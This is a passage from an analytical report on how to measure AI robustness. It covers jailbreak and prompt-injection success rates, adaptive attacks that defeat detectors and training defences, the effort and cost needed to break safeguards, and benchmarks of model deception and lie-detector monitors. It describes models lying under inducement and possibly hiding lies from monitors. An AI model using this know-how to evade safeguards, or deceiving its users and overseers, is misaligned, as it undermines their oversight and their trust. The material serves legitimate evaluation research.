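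The low R² is uncertain. If it comes from a straight-line fit, the correlation between capability and robustness is about 0.31. With 19 models, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.17 to 0.67, so the data are compatible with anything from no relationship to a fairly strong one. They are hard to reconcile with the correlation of about 0.91 that an R² of 0.83 implies.

### Why the two results differ

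Several differences between the studies could contribute, and none of them is obviously enough alone.

The most obvious difference is in the attackers. In the pairings experiment, a model with a middling exam score wrote new attacks for each target, and the best targets scored well above it. The contest attacks came from people who competed for money over a month, and the organisers kept only attacks that had already worked at least once. If these attackers were more capable than nearly all of the targets, capability would protect the targets less. But the table shows that this can't be the whole explanation, because even against an attacker fixed at 89.8%, the curve predicts that success falls from 89% to 64% as the target's score rises from 62% to 80%, a large enough drop to notice.

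A narrower range of target capability also lowers R², even if the underlying relationship is the same. Panfilov and colleagues included models that scored below 20% on their exam as well as OpenAI's o3, while the contest used mostly frontier models. As a rough check, halving the spread of capability would reduce an R² of 0.83 to about 0.55. Reducing it to 0.097 would require cutting the spread to about a seventh, so range is probably a partial explanation at best.

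The two studies also count different failures. HarmBench mostly tests whether a model will write something harmful, while in the contest an attack often succeeded only if the agent used its tools to carry out a forbidden action. More capable agents may be harder to divert, but they may also be less likely to fail at the attacker's task once diverted, a protection *WASP* calls "security by incompetence". These two effects could partly cancel, and neither study separates them.

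Some protection comes from outside the model, such as a classifier, a smaller model that screens conversations and blocks harmful ones. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. No capability score can predict the difference in protection between them, because they have the same capability. When Anthropic launched an earlier version, Fable 5, in June 2026, an older model, Opus 4.8, answered some risky queries instead, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

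Greater capability can even be a disadvantage when a model relies on outside safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute gives the example of an attacker who uses a language or code that the model understands but its weaker monitor doesn't. It's less clear how much this contributed to the R² of 0.097, since the contest scored agents on their own rules and some of the models may have had no outside safeguards.

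Developers' investment is the most persuasive explanation because both studies contain evidence for it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) attributes differences between models mostly to the resources companies put into building and testing defences. In the pairings experiment, the four exceptions were models with unusually heavy safety training. Developers seem to have spent similar effort on the remaining models, and capability predicts jailbreak success among them quite well. AISI made no such exclusion. The curve's constants can differ greatly between developers, and if they vary a lot compared with capability, capability will explain little.

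A model's general capability is therefore weak evidence of how robust a particular product is. The pairings experiment is more informative about how much danger a stronger attacker adds when the target stays the same. The researchers tested this directly by running up to 22 attackers against each target, and nothing in the contest contradicts that evidence.

The disagreement matters for matched metrics because the flat 31% relies on a more capable target gaining as much as a more capable attacker does. If AISI is right that capability alone barely protects a target, and the experiment's result for attackers holds, a one-logit gain on both sides would raise the attacker's success from 31% towards 72%. Developers would then have to improve their safeguards with every generation to keep the matched rate level.

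### Attacks adapted to the defence

Both studies used attackers that ignored how a particular defence works. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using attackers that studied each defence first. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. The original tests had used saved prompts from earlier work, or general-purpose automated attacks with small budgets.

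The team chose an attack for each defence and ran it with a lot of computing power. Each automated attack repeatedly produces candidate prompts, scores the results, and uses the most promising prompts to produce better ones. One version trains the attacking model as it goes, and another uses an evolutionary search in which a language model generates the mutations. The team also held a contest with over 500 human participants. Attack success exceeded 90% against most of the defences.

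Spotlighting, for example, marks the text that a model should trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's instruction after any untrusted material. A benchmark's saved attacks had success rates as low as 1% against these defences, while the adapted search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. For MetaSecAlign, which trains models to resist injected instructions, the attack success rate rose from a published 2% to 96%. Circuit Breakers, which trains models to resist jailbreaks, failed every time.

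Four of the defences were detectors that screen text for attacks. Three of them let through more than 90% of attacks, and the fourth, PIGuard, let through 71%. Many successful prompts looked like ordinary workplace instructions, so a detector strict enough to catch them would also block a lot of legitimate text. Another defence, MELON, runs the model twice and compares its actions. Information about how MELON works raised the search's success rate against it from 76% to 95%.

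A rise in attack success from 1% to 95% is 7.5 logits. On the median curve from the pairings experiment, an attacker would need to gain about 4.4 logits of capability for the same rise, equivalent to going from 10% to 90% on the exam. The two studies used different targets and tasks, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that adapting the attack can matter as much as a huge increase in the attacker's general ability. The 31% success rate for an attacker as capable as its target is therefore probably too low for one that knows the defence.

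These results are close to a best-available-attacker metric for 2025. Their main weakness as a measure of real risk is that the attackers had advantages. The search against the detectors could see each detector's confidence score, which a real attacker may not. The team also deliberately set no tight limit on computing, so the figures show that the defences can fail but not how much computing it takes to break them. Nasr and colleagues warn against ranking the defences by these numbers because they tested different defences on different benchmarks. They still recommend detectors as one layer of protection because they stop unsophisticated attackers. The old figure of 1% may be about right for someone who copies prompts off the internet.

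On a subset of scenarios and defences, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time and the human contestants collectively succeeded 100% of the time. One success by any contestant was enough to count, so this result does not necessarily contradict the forecast that human red teaming will fade. If a lone attacker had an 11% chance of breaking a model, 20 attackers working independently would have a 90% chance of at least one success. Individual testers could become much less useful while large crowds and determined members of the public keep finding jailbreaks.

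### How developers report robustness

Developers publish many of their robustness results in system cards, documents that accompany a model and describe its tests and safeguards. In these cards, they mostly use fixed tests to compare one model with the next.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its set of cyber jailbreak tests, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The share of requests not refused fell from 41% to 8.5%, a drop of 2.0 logits and a substantial improvement against those prompts. Nobody has shown that the slope of the median curve applies here, but if it does, an attacker could cancel this improvement by gaining about 1.2 logits of capability, for instance by going from 80% to 93% on the exam.

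In the model's system card, OpenAI also attributes its confidence in Astra's robustness to internal and external jailbreak testing and to fixing the flaws found. Testers who can change their approach are closer to the best available attacker. But fixing flaws during testing changes the model, so the results don't give a simple failure rate for the finished product. To get one, OpenAI would need to run a new round of attacks on the final version.

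Anthropic's recent results are more mixed, and show that newer models don't always do better even on a fixed test. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on an external prompt-injection benchmark from Gray Swan. It also reported that the later Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, although the safety instructions on Anthropic's chat site improved its results.

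Changing the test makes trends harder to follow. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 resisted prompt injection better than Sonnet 4.6, based partly on a new benchmark. A harder benchmark is a more informative test of a developer's newest model, but the developer can't extend the old trend line without running the older models on it too. Anthropic also reports that Sonnet 5 refused malicious cyber requests much more reliably but refused more legitimate ones as well, so some of the gain on that test may come from extra caution.

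Outside firms also run fixed tests on successive models. 0DIN, which pays people for finding jailbreaks, tried its catalogue of known techniques on three Claude models. It found 130 that worked on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The last figure is too low because 0DIN lost access to Fable 5 before it finished testing. The trend is still encouraging for known jailbreaks, but it doesn't measure how hard it would be to find new ones.

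The narrowest figure concerns a single attack. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that after a jailbreak of Fable 5 led to US export controls, Anthropic added a classifier that blocks the technique "in over 99% of cases". That shows the company fixed the problem it knew about, but given the results of Nasr and colleagues, the figure is not a reliable forecast of what happens when attackers respond to the new classifier.

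Outside tests offer some evidence about Google's older systems. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports that in the AISI and Gray Swan contest, one fixed attack, simple and reusable, made Gemini 1.5 Flash break the rules in 58% of scenarios, Gemini 2.0 Flash in 50% and Gemini 1.5 Pro in 45%. Using an adapted attack, Nasr and colleagues got past Model Armor, Google's commercial detector, more than 90% of the time with Gemini 2.5 Pro behind it. Both tests predate Gemini 4, so they are weak evidence of how Google's newest models would do.

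None of these figures comes from a matched test, though a few vary the attacker's persistence. Superalign, a personal website, reproduces prompt-injection results from the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model. Attackers targeting an agent that operated a computer through its screen succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt. With 200 attempts, they succeeded 78.6% of the time, or 57.1% with extra safeguards switched on. In a restricted coding environment, 200 attempts produced no successes.

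If each attempt on the screen-operating agent had an independent 17.8% chance of success, an attacker would succeed within ten attempts 86% of the time. The actual success rate was lower than that even after 200 attempts, so some goals must have been much harder to achieve than others. The extra safeguards helped, but an attacker with 200 attempts against the protected agent still succeeded more than three times as often as one with a single attempt against the unprotected agent.

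## Effort and cost needed to break a safeguard

A safeguard's measured attack success rate can change greatly with the attacker's budget. If each attempt to break a safeguard has an independent 1% chance of success, 100 attempts will succeed at least once 63% of the time. A second safeguard, ten times as strong, has a 0.1% chance of being broken per attempt. Both would look almost perfect in a test with one attempt and almost useless in a test with 5,000, where even the stronger one would fail more than 99% of the time. Measuring the effort needed to break them makes the tenfold difference clear, since an attacker needs 69 attempts for an even chance of breaking the first and 693 for the second.

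### Work factor and key length

Security engineers call the effort needed to break a system its work factor. The clearest case is encryption, where the simplest attack is to try every possible key. A key that is b bits long has 2^b possible values, so an attacker needs about 2^(b−1) trials on average. Each extra bit doubles the attacker's work but adds very little to the user's.

How long a key needs to be depends on how much computing attackers can afford, and that amount keeps growing. Lenstra and Verheul, in *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes* (2001), turned the growth into a formula. They started from the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which dates from 1977 and has 56-bit keys, and assumed that it was good enough for commercial use until 1982. Breaking it took about 500,000 Mips Years, where one Mips Year is the work that a VAX 11/780, a computer of the late 1970s, could do in a year.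 They then assumed that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 18 months and that attackers' budgets double every ten years. The amount of work that is still safely out of reach in year y is therefore

W(y) = 500,000 × 2^((y − 1982)/1.5) × 2^((y − 1982)/10) Mips Years.

Over a decade, the first factor grows about 100-fold and the second doubles, so attackers can do about 200 times as much work. Keys need nearly eight more bits each decade to keep up. On these assumptions, a user who found 56 bits adequate in 1982 needs about 79 bits in 2012 and 90 in 2026. A 128-bit key would be adequate until about 2076.

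The formula makes the attacker's growth explicit, so anyone who disagrees with the 18-month figure can substitute another. Its predictions can also be compared with DES-cracking machines. A 1980 design, scaled down to cost $1 million, would have needed about 100 days to find a key. The formula predicts that thirteen years of growth would cut this to about six hours, and the engineer Mike Wiener's 1993 design for a $1 million machine needed 3.5 hours. The prediction was less accurate for a machine built in 1998 for $130,000, which was about 24 times slower than predicted, apparently because small machines are inefficient.

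Published attacks may also lag behind secret ones. According to Lenstra and Verheul, someone at the conference where Wiener presented his design offered him a similar machine, already five years old, at 85% of the cost.

Attackers get better methods as well as faster computers. For RSA, which relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, Lenstra and Verheul assumed that better algorithms would halve the effort an attack takes every 18 months. Together with growth in computing and budgets, that means a new RSA key has to be about 20,000 times harder to break each decade, measured by today's algorithms. They also warned that "a single bright idea" could invalidate any of these forecasts, as a new attack had broken the knapsack systems of the 1980s. Giry (2020), in *Cryptographic Key Length Recommendation*, notes that quantum computers will significantly change the strength estimates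 for RSA and elliptic-curve keys once they become practical.

Safeguards on AI models are in a worse position than RSA. New attack methods arrive often, and Nasr and colleagues found that adapting an attack to a defence can raise its success rate from 1% to 95%. Developers have no equivalent of adding a bit, which would double the attacker's work with almost no extra effort on their part. A developer who reports that a jailbreak takes seven hours would need something like the formula above to say how long that will stay true.

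A work factor is an average, and attackers may settle for less than an even chance of success. Someone who searches a tenth of the possible DES keys has a 10% chance of finding the right one, while a tenth of the expected work against an elliptic-curve system gives only a 1% chance. Two systems with the same work factor can therefore offer different protection against attackers who put in little effort, so a full comparison needs the probability of success at each level of effort.

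### Computation to 50% risk

In *Risk Under Pressure*, published in June 2026, Malikeh Ehghaghi and colleagues plot such curves for language models. They measure effort in floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. A model with N parameters needs about 2NL operations to process L tokens (words or parts of words), and computing gradients adds about twice that number. They add up the operations used by the target, by the judge that scores each response and by any model that writes the attacks.

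Each attack could make up to ten queries on each of the 200 requests in HarmBench. A risk-compute curve plots the share of requests broken after each number of queries against the average computation spent per request. The computation to 50% risk is the computation at which the curve first reaches 50%, and it is infinite if the attack doesn't reach 50% within ten queries.

Of the three attacks, the one that uses the least compute picks at random from eight templates, such as a role-play scene or an encoded version of the request. PAIR has a model rewrite the prompt after each failure. GCG adds a string of characters to the prompt, uses the target's gradients to propose changes to that string, and runs 128 candidates through the target at each step to find the best. The table gives the results for three sizes of Qwen2.5 in trillions of operations, with the success rate within ten queries in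 brackets.

| Attack | 0.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 20.0 (99%) | 173.7 (81%) | 399.7 (73%) |
| PAIR | 15.5 (99%) | 33.9 (97%) | 38.9 (97%) |
| Templates | 8.2 (99%) | 13.4 (98%) | 22.8 (94%) |

The computation needed to reach 50% risk rises 20-fold from the smallest model to the largest for GCG, but only 2.8-fold for templates. *Risk Under Pressure* concludes that size gives strong protection against attacks that need a lot of computation and little protection against those that don't. The rises were almost the same on a second benchmark, JailbreakBench (19.8-fold and 2.7-fold), although it shares some of its requests with HarmBench.

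Much of the 20-fold rise may come from model size rather than better defence. The largest model is about 15 times the size of the smallest, so each pass through it takes about 15 times as much computation, and GCG spends most of its computation on passes through the target. Size could therefore explain up to a 15-fold rise, which would leave a factor of only 1.3 for resistance. That factor is probably somewhat larger, because the judge uses the same amount of computation whatever the target. With templates, the judge accounts for most of the computation because it has 8 billion parameters and reads far more text than the target writes. The target's size therefore hardly affects the total, and most of the 2.8-fold rise probably comes from extra queries.

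The contrast between 20 and 2.8 therefore depends heavily on where each attack uses its computation. The success rates are better evidence for the researchers' conclusion. Within ten queries, GCG's success rate fell from 99% to 73%, while the templates' rate fell only from 99% to 94%. An attacker who has to run the larger model still needs more computation, but a developer could cause the same increase by making a model wastefully large.

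Comparing models of the same size avoids this problem. The researchers tested an 8-billion-parameter model, Tulu 3, after each stage of its training. Using templates to break the safeguard on half the requests took 9.2 trillion operations before any safety training and 52.4 trillion after the first stage, in which the model learns from example answers. The figure then fell to 40.9 trillion after training on people's preferences between answers, and to 25.7 trillion after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. The later stages undid more than half of the gain from the first. Developers normally release the final version, which here was easier to break than the version from the first stage.

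The curves can also cross. Safety-focused reinforcement learning made Qwen3 4B slightly easier to break with PAIR at small budgets and harder at large ones, so a test at a single budget could rank either version as safer. The same training made the model easier to break with GCG. The original never reached 50% risk within ten queries, while the safety-trained version reached it after 189 trillion operations. The researchers suggest that the training used ordinary-language attacks and left the model unprepared for strings of odd characters.

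In another experiment, the researchers developed GCG attacks on the smallest Qwen2.5 model and used them against Qwen3 8B, as someone might do to attack a closed model. The success rate rose quickly with effort at first, then levelled off at around 15%, so it seems this attack could not have succeeded on most of the remaining requests.

All three attacks are also older, published methods not tailored to the particular defence. The computation needed to reach 50% risk is therefore still a kind of fixed test, and a better attack could suddenly lower it. This measure also leaves out the attacker's skill, which matters most against the best-defended systems.

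### Hours of expert work

The UK AI Security Institute measures how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across a range of harmful requests. It looks for jailbreaks that get answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. In tests of protection against biological misuse, the time rose about 40-fold, from 10 minutes to over 7 hours, between two systems released six months apart. The expert found and used a publicly known weakness in the first test, while the second required a new jailbreak.

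The two finished attacks worked about equally well, and AISI has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested. A pass-or-fail test would therefore have shown no progress.

The 40-fold rise in search time comes from only two searches, and luck affects how long a search takes. If an expert has a constant chance of success in each minute, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of average search times would run from about 1 to over 1,600. The second test required a new attack, which is better evidence of progress than the 40-fold figure. AISI also doesn't name the systems, so the figure could reflect one developer's improvement or a difference between two developers.

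Biological misuse is also one of the most heavily defended areas. Davies reports that breaking one model's safeguards took about 5 hours for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful content. This 30-fold gap within a single model is nearly as large as the gap between the two systems. He also found open-weight models about 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

Newer figures exist, but they don't continue the same series. AISI had listed no second edition of its trends report by late October 2026. Its researchers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for cyber requests against OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder. For GPT-5.6, released in July 2026, OpenAI reports that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing, often within hours, and expected to find more. Six hours would be a large improvement on the 10 minutes that Davies gives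 for harms other than biological misuse, but no improvement on the 7 hours for biology. We can't tell which comparison is right without repeated tests in one domain.

The test conditions also affect these times. AISI could read the reasoning of GPT-5.6's safety monitor, the exact wording of the policy it enforced, and the labels its classifiers gave each message. In earlier work on biological safeguards, OpenAI also gave AISI versions of its models with some guardrails removed, and switched off certain protections and enforcement so that testers could probe one part at a time. Real attackers have none of this access, and repeated attempts can get their accounts banned, so they would probably need longer. AISI expects novices to need far longer. The recorded hours also don't account for the knowledge testers already had. OpenAI says many of its outside red-teamers build up knowledge of its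 defences from one launch to the next.

### Prices for automated attacks

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the nonprofit research organisation FAR.AI, gives the cost of breaking a safeguard in dollars. It describes a toolkit that splits known jailbreaks into components and recombines them automatically. FAR.AI sent several hundred thousand prompts to four models and calculated what an attacker with the toolkit would spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain.

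Breaking Grok 4.5's safeguards cost $58 across every domain and $24 for cyber requests alone. Breaking Gemini 3.1 Pro's cost less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000 if one exists. All four models faced the same attacks, so these costs can be compared fairly. But they assume a low-effort attacker, and for some models jailbreaking expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold.

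The effort needed to break GPT-5.6's safeguards seems to vary widely with the attacker. OpenAI spent over 700,000 GPU-hours, or about 80 years on a single processor, on an automated search for universal jailbreaks. The best jailbreak it found let an attacker solve 10% of the tasks in CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity problems, and further fixes reduced that to zero. AISI's experts, who had inside access, often needed only hours. The comparison is loose because OpenAI kept fixing the system between rounds, and the 700,000 hours cover many searches rather than a single break. Still, the amount of computing used in an automated search is poor evidence that a skilled person would find the same safeguard hard to break.

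### When the experts use AI

An hour of expert work is harder to interpret now that experts no longer write every prompt by hand. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes AISI's team sending a chatbot thousands of automated prompts after it refused a request. The chatbot eventually complied. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. An hour of expert work at AISI in 2026 therefore probably involves much more automation than an hour in 2024.

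Let W be the work needed to break a safeguard, in some fixed unit, and q the work an expert does per hour. The measured time is W/q. If better tools raise q fivefold, a safeguard that took 7 hours to break now takes 1.4, although the safeguard has not changed. A new safeguard that takes 7 hours with the better tools takes five times as much work to break as the old one, but the published figure is the same. Lenstra and Verheul avoided this problem by measuring work in Mips Years and stating separately how many of them a dollar would buy.

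AISI could estimate the growth of q by timing how long experts with current tools take to break an old system. The experts would have to be unfamiliar with how it was broken before, since knowing that could shorten their times.

Hacking tests give a rough hint of how quickly attacks are getting cheaper. OpenAI reports that Irregular, a security company, estimated GPT-6 Astra's cost per successful solution at about a third of GPT-5.6 Sol's, assuming the same price per token. The two models came out a few months apart. Five such steps would make attacks 243 times cheaper, more than the 200-fold growth that Lenstra and Verheul allowed for a decade. This is a single comparison, and it covers hacking tasks rather than jailbreaks. But if the cost of finding jailbreaks falls anywhere near this fast, the time it took to break a safeguard last year is a poor guide to how long it would take attackers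 this year.

### Whether the attack is worth its cost

A rational attacker goes ahead if pV > C, where p is the chance of success, V is the value of success and C is the cost. *Risk Under Pressure* uses this reasoning to argue that developers should aim to raise the cost beyond what realistic attackers will accept, without expecting perfect robustness. The same cost can deter one attacker and not another. Spending $14,000 makes no sense for someone who wants a free answer to a forbidden question, while seven hours of jailbreaking would matter little to a group planning months of laboratory work on a weapon.

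Reusing a jailbreak also lowers the cost per task. If an attacker finds a universal jailbreak for $14,000 and uses it on 1,000 tasks, each task costs $14. A quick repair limits the number of uses, so the time a developer takes to notice an attack matters as well as the time an attacker takes to find it. Developers can't repair models whose weights people have already downloaded.

OpenAI answers the point about determined groups in its threat model for biological and chemical weapons. It says it worries less about a single harmful response because an attacker would probably need repeated, tailored help over many steps, and refusals, blocks and bans can add delay at each step. This is plausible for a jailbreak that works once. Unless monitoring catches the account, it is less reassuring for a universal jailbreak, which by definition keeps working from one request to the next.

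What an attacker gains by breaking a safeguard is harder to measure than the effort and cost of breaking it. The UK AI Security Institute warns that a model's compliance doesn't show whether its answers are accurate or whether a novice could use them. OpenAI's test on CyberGym comes closer to measuring the attacker's gain because it counts tasks solved. With blocking switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks under the best jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's capability.

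Even cryptographers find it hard to put a price on an attack. Lenstra and Verheul preferred to compare systems by the computation needed to break them, because dollar costs depend on subjective choices. They estimated that the same amount of work could cost up to 2,600 times as much on ordinary PCs as on special-purpose hardware, but advised readers to take that figure "with a large grain of salt".

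*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* points out that an attacker refused by one model will probably try others, so the attacker's cost depends on the cheapest model that can do the task. Raising the cost of breaking GPT-5.6 Sol from $14,000 to $140,000 would not stop an attacker whose task Grok 4.5 can do for $58.

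## Deception tests as models become more capable

Most deception tests have no attacker, so testers can't measure progress by the resources an attack requires. They can make a test harder by changing the task, the pressure to lie, the listener or the detector. Which of these they should change depends on what they want to measure, because published deception rates describe at least four different quantities.

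### Four quantities

Suppose a tester asks a model many questions and gives it a reason to answer falsely. Let k be the share of questions to which the model knows the answer, l the share of those on which it lies, and u the share of its lies that a detector misses. Then

overall lie rate = k × l

undetected lie rate = k × l × u.

Under this definition, a model can lie only about what it knows, so l is how often the model lies when it knows the truth. Ability to deceive is separate from all of these and is the share of listeners a model can fool when it tries.

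More capable models know more, which raises the overall lie rate. If a small model knows the answers to half the questions and lies on 40% of those, its overall rate is 20%. A larger model that knows 90% of the answers and also lies on 40% of those has an overall rate of 36%. In agent tasks, greater capability can also lower the overall rate, because an agent that finishes its job has no failure to cover up.

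| Quantity | What a fixed test holds constant | What a matched test would scale |
|---|---|---|
| Overall lie rate | The tasks | Task difficulty, so that every model has something to hide equally often |
| Lie rate when the model knows the truth | The questions and the pressure | Question difficulty, and how hard the pressure is to see through |
| Ability to deceive | The listener | The listener's capability |
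| Undetected lie rate | The detector | The detector's capability |

### Honesty and accuracy

In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) separate what a model believes from what it says. They first send a prompt that makes the truth inconvenient, such as a request for a press statement that an awkward fact would undermine. They then ask about the same fact three times in neutral terms, and add two related questions if it is a yes-or-no question. If the neutral answers conflict, they record that the model has no belief. A judge model extracts the claim from each answer, and a program compares the claim made under pressure with the belief. They count a mismatch as a lie, but don't count evasive answers as lies.

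Two checks from outside the pipeline give the method some support. Hand labels on 150 examples matched the automated result 86.4% of the time. When the researchers took GPT-4o out of its role and asked whether it had just lied, its answers matched their labels 83.6% of the time.

Among the ten models listed, lie rates ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Across 27 models, training computation had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy (whether a model's beliefs are true) and −0.60 with honesty. A developer who used an accuracy test to measure honesty would therefore have reported steady progress while the models lied more.

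If the 27 models were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the honesty correlation would be about −0.8 to −0.3. But they come from only five families, so the real uncertainty is larger.

The honesty score also depends on how often a model has a belief to contradict. Ren and colleagues define honesty as one minus the share of all examples on which the model lies, and a model with no belief can't lie, so their score equals 1 − k × l. They found that larger models give consistent answers more often, so k rises with scale, and some of the fall in honesty may come from larger models having more beliefs to contradict. In the example above, the honesty score would drop from 80% to 64% with no change in how readily the model lies. Dividing the number of lies by the number of examples on which the model has a belief gives l.

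Later results on the same benchmark suggest that training choices affect honesty more than scale does. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives honesty scores of around 45% for most of the models it compares, but 88.3% for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports that honesty varies widely among models of similar size and accuracy. The pattern was the same for jailbreak resistance, where heavy safety training produced the largest exceptions to the capability trend.

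### Raising the pressure to lie

MASK puts every model under the same pressure. *DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) varies the pressure, using 1,532 tasks written in two versions. The neutral version contains ordinary instructions. The other adds a threat, a reward, a gap in the checking or a conflict between goals, but keeps the same facts and tools. The researchers tested nine recent models and used Claude Fable 5 as the judge. Its verdicts matched those of human reviewers in 97 of 100 sampled cases.

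The inducement changed which models looked honest. In long tasks where new facts forced agents to revisit earlier work, Grok 4.5 deceived in 3% of neutral cases and Claude Opus 5 in 58%. With an inducement, Grok 4.5 deceived in almost every case and Opus 5 in 83%. GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest rate with an inducement, at 48%, up from 1.5% in neutral cases.

The effect of capability on deception varied by task. More capable models generally deceived less under inducement when reporting tool results, but slightly more when coding. In the long tasks, most models scored so close to 100% that the test could hardly distinguish them.

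Adding pressure may not make a deception test harder in the way that a stronger attacker would, because more pressure can produce less deception. In a follow-up on Opus 5, a single inducement produced deception in 58.7% of cases. Four at once produced it in only 19.3%, while refusals rose from 24.2% to 57.0%. Xu and colleagues suggest that combining inducements makes the manipulation obvious. They tested only one model and one order of inducements, so the exact figures may not generalise. Still, a tester who matched pressure to capability this way could give the most capable models the easiest test. Making inducements harder to notice as models become more capable would probably work better.

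### Ability without inclination

Capability gains raise deception scores most directly in tests that tell a model to deceive. *Caught in the Act* (2025) asked Qwen models for deceptive arguments and classified 66.5% of the 1.5-billion-parameter model's responses as deceptive, compared with 79.2% for the 14-billion-parameter model. The larger model was better at following the instruction, but that is little evidence of what it would do without one. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) makes the same point about earlier work in which newer models did better at deception tasks. Because the experimenters supplied the goal, the results are evidence of skill and not of a deceptive aim that arose in the model.

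A model's honesty may also be a poor guide to its skill at deceiving. *Lies We Can See* (2026) compared 12 models' MASK scores with how often each won a social deduction game as the secret impostor, and found no significant relationship. But with 12 models, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.58 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate one.

If the listener stays the same, more capable models will tend to fool it more often, whatever their inclination to deceive. A matched test pairs each model with a listener about as capable as it is, as in deception games that researchers score with Elo ratings.

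### When a monitor raises fewer alerts

A monitor logs only the lies it catches, so a falling count can mean that a model is lying less or hiding its lies better. In *Thinking Out Loud*, Coffey, Odoi and colleagues (2026) had one model sell another a used car with a failing transmission. They told the seller to conceal the fault, and a 2-billion-parameter monitor read the seller's private reasoning alongside its messages.

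Across 100 negotiations with the same small buyer, the monitor raised 179 alerts about a 2-billion-parameter seller and 108 about a 235-billion-parameter one. The researchers checked 20 alerts for each seller by hand and judged 13 correct for the small model and 18 for the large one. If those proportions hold for all the alerts, about 116 and 97 were correct, so most of the difference came from false alarms about the small model, which sometimes confused its role. Nobody checked the messages that raised no alert, so the remaining difference may mean that the large model was more honest or that it hid its deception better.

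A wider capability gap between judge and deceiver sometimes hurts the deceiver. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) tests peer prediction, which scores an answer by how much it helps to predict what another model will say. A judge that can solve the problem alone gains little from any answer, so honest and deceptive answers get similar scores. A weaker judge relies more on the answers it receives, so the scores differ more. In the paper's experiments, the method resisted deception better as the gap widened. A test that matched judge and deceiver in capability would miss this advantage.

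### Training with a lie detector

Developers often train models on preferences. A labeller picks the better of two answers, a reward model learns to predict those choices, and the main model trains to earn a high reward. If the labeller believes the model's lies, training rewards lying. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) tested a safeguard called SOLiD, which uses a lie detector to select the answers that need a more careful labeller.

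The dataset has 65,000 examples, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer. In one, an assistant is helping an activist plan a protest against a company and has learned that her personal data leaked to that company. When she asks how the planning is going, the deceptive answer praises the plans and leaves out the leak.

The detector is a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the numbers inside one of the model's middle layers. The researchers trained a new probe for each model. Answers that the probe flags go to an expensive labeller, who prefers the truth, and the rest go to a cheap one, who prefers a good lie. Both labellers are simulated. An unflagged lie earns 2 points, a truthful answer 1 and a flagged lie −1, and the chance that the lie beats the truth is

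e^(lie's points) / (e^(lie's points) + e^(truth's points)).

That gives an unflagged lie a 73% chance of winning and a flagged one a 12% chance. The researchers then trained each model on the winning answers and afterwards against a reward model, limiting how far this second stage could change the model. Finally, they measured the share of all its responses that were deceptive and that the probe missed even at a very strict setting.

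With the probe set to catch 99% of lies during labelling, this undetected share fell from 34% for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to 14% for one with 405 billion.

Fixing the detection rate makes the models comparable. Otherwise, a developer could reduce undetected deception in any model by lowering the probe's threshold, and larger models also tend to have better probes. The researchers hold the rate at 99%, so the same share of lies reaches the cheap labeller at every model size. A lie then beats the truth in about 12.5% of comparisons, compared with about 36% if the detection rate were 60%. Differences between models at the same setting therefore come from what they learn from similar labels, and a better probe produces fewer false alarms.

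The 99% detection rate applies to lies in the dataset. The trained models' own lies were much harder to catch. Even at the stricter setting, at least 14% of responses were undetected lies, and retraining the probes on the trained models didn't change this. A detection rate measured on a fixed test before training can be a poor forecast of how well probes will catch lies the model produces later.

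The improvement with size is less certain at lower detection rates. For Llama, it is robust at 80% and above, but below that it is only marginally significant and depends on a single run of the largest model. Six Qwen models showed the same trend at 90% and 99%, but no significant trend at 70% or below. Two effects seem to oppose each other. Larger models were less deceptive before the final stage of training, but at detection rates up to 80%, larger reward models also learned the cheap labeller's preference for unflagged lies more accurately. At high detection rates, there are few such lies to learn from.

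The method also depends on training the probe on the right kind of data. A probe trained on MASK and used on the paper's own dataset missed about as much deception as before, but raised far more false alarms. For Qwen models, a probe set to catch 90% of lies flagged more than 30% of truthful answers. If 1 answer in 100 were a lie, only about 3 in 100 flags would be correct. A probe trained on answers written by other models did even worse on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's own answers, flagging more than half of the truthful ones at high detection rates. When the detection rate is fixed, the share of undetected lies does not reflect these false alarms.

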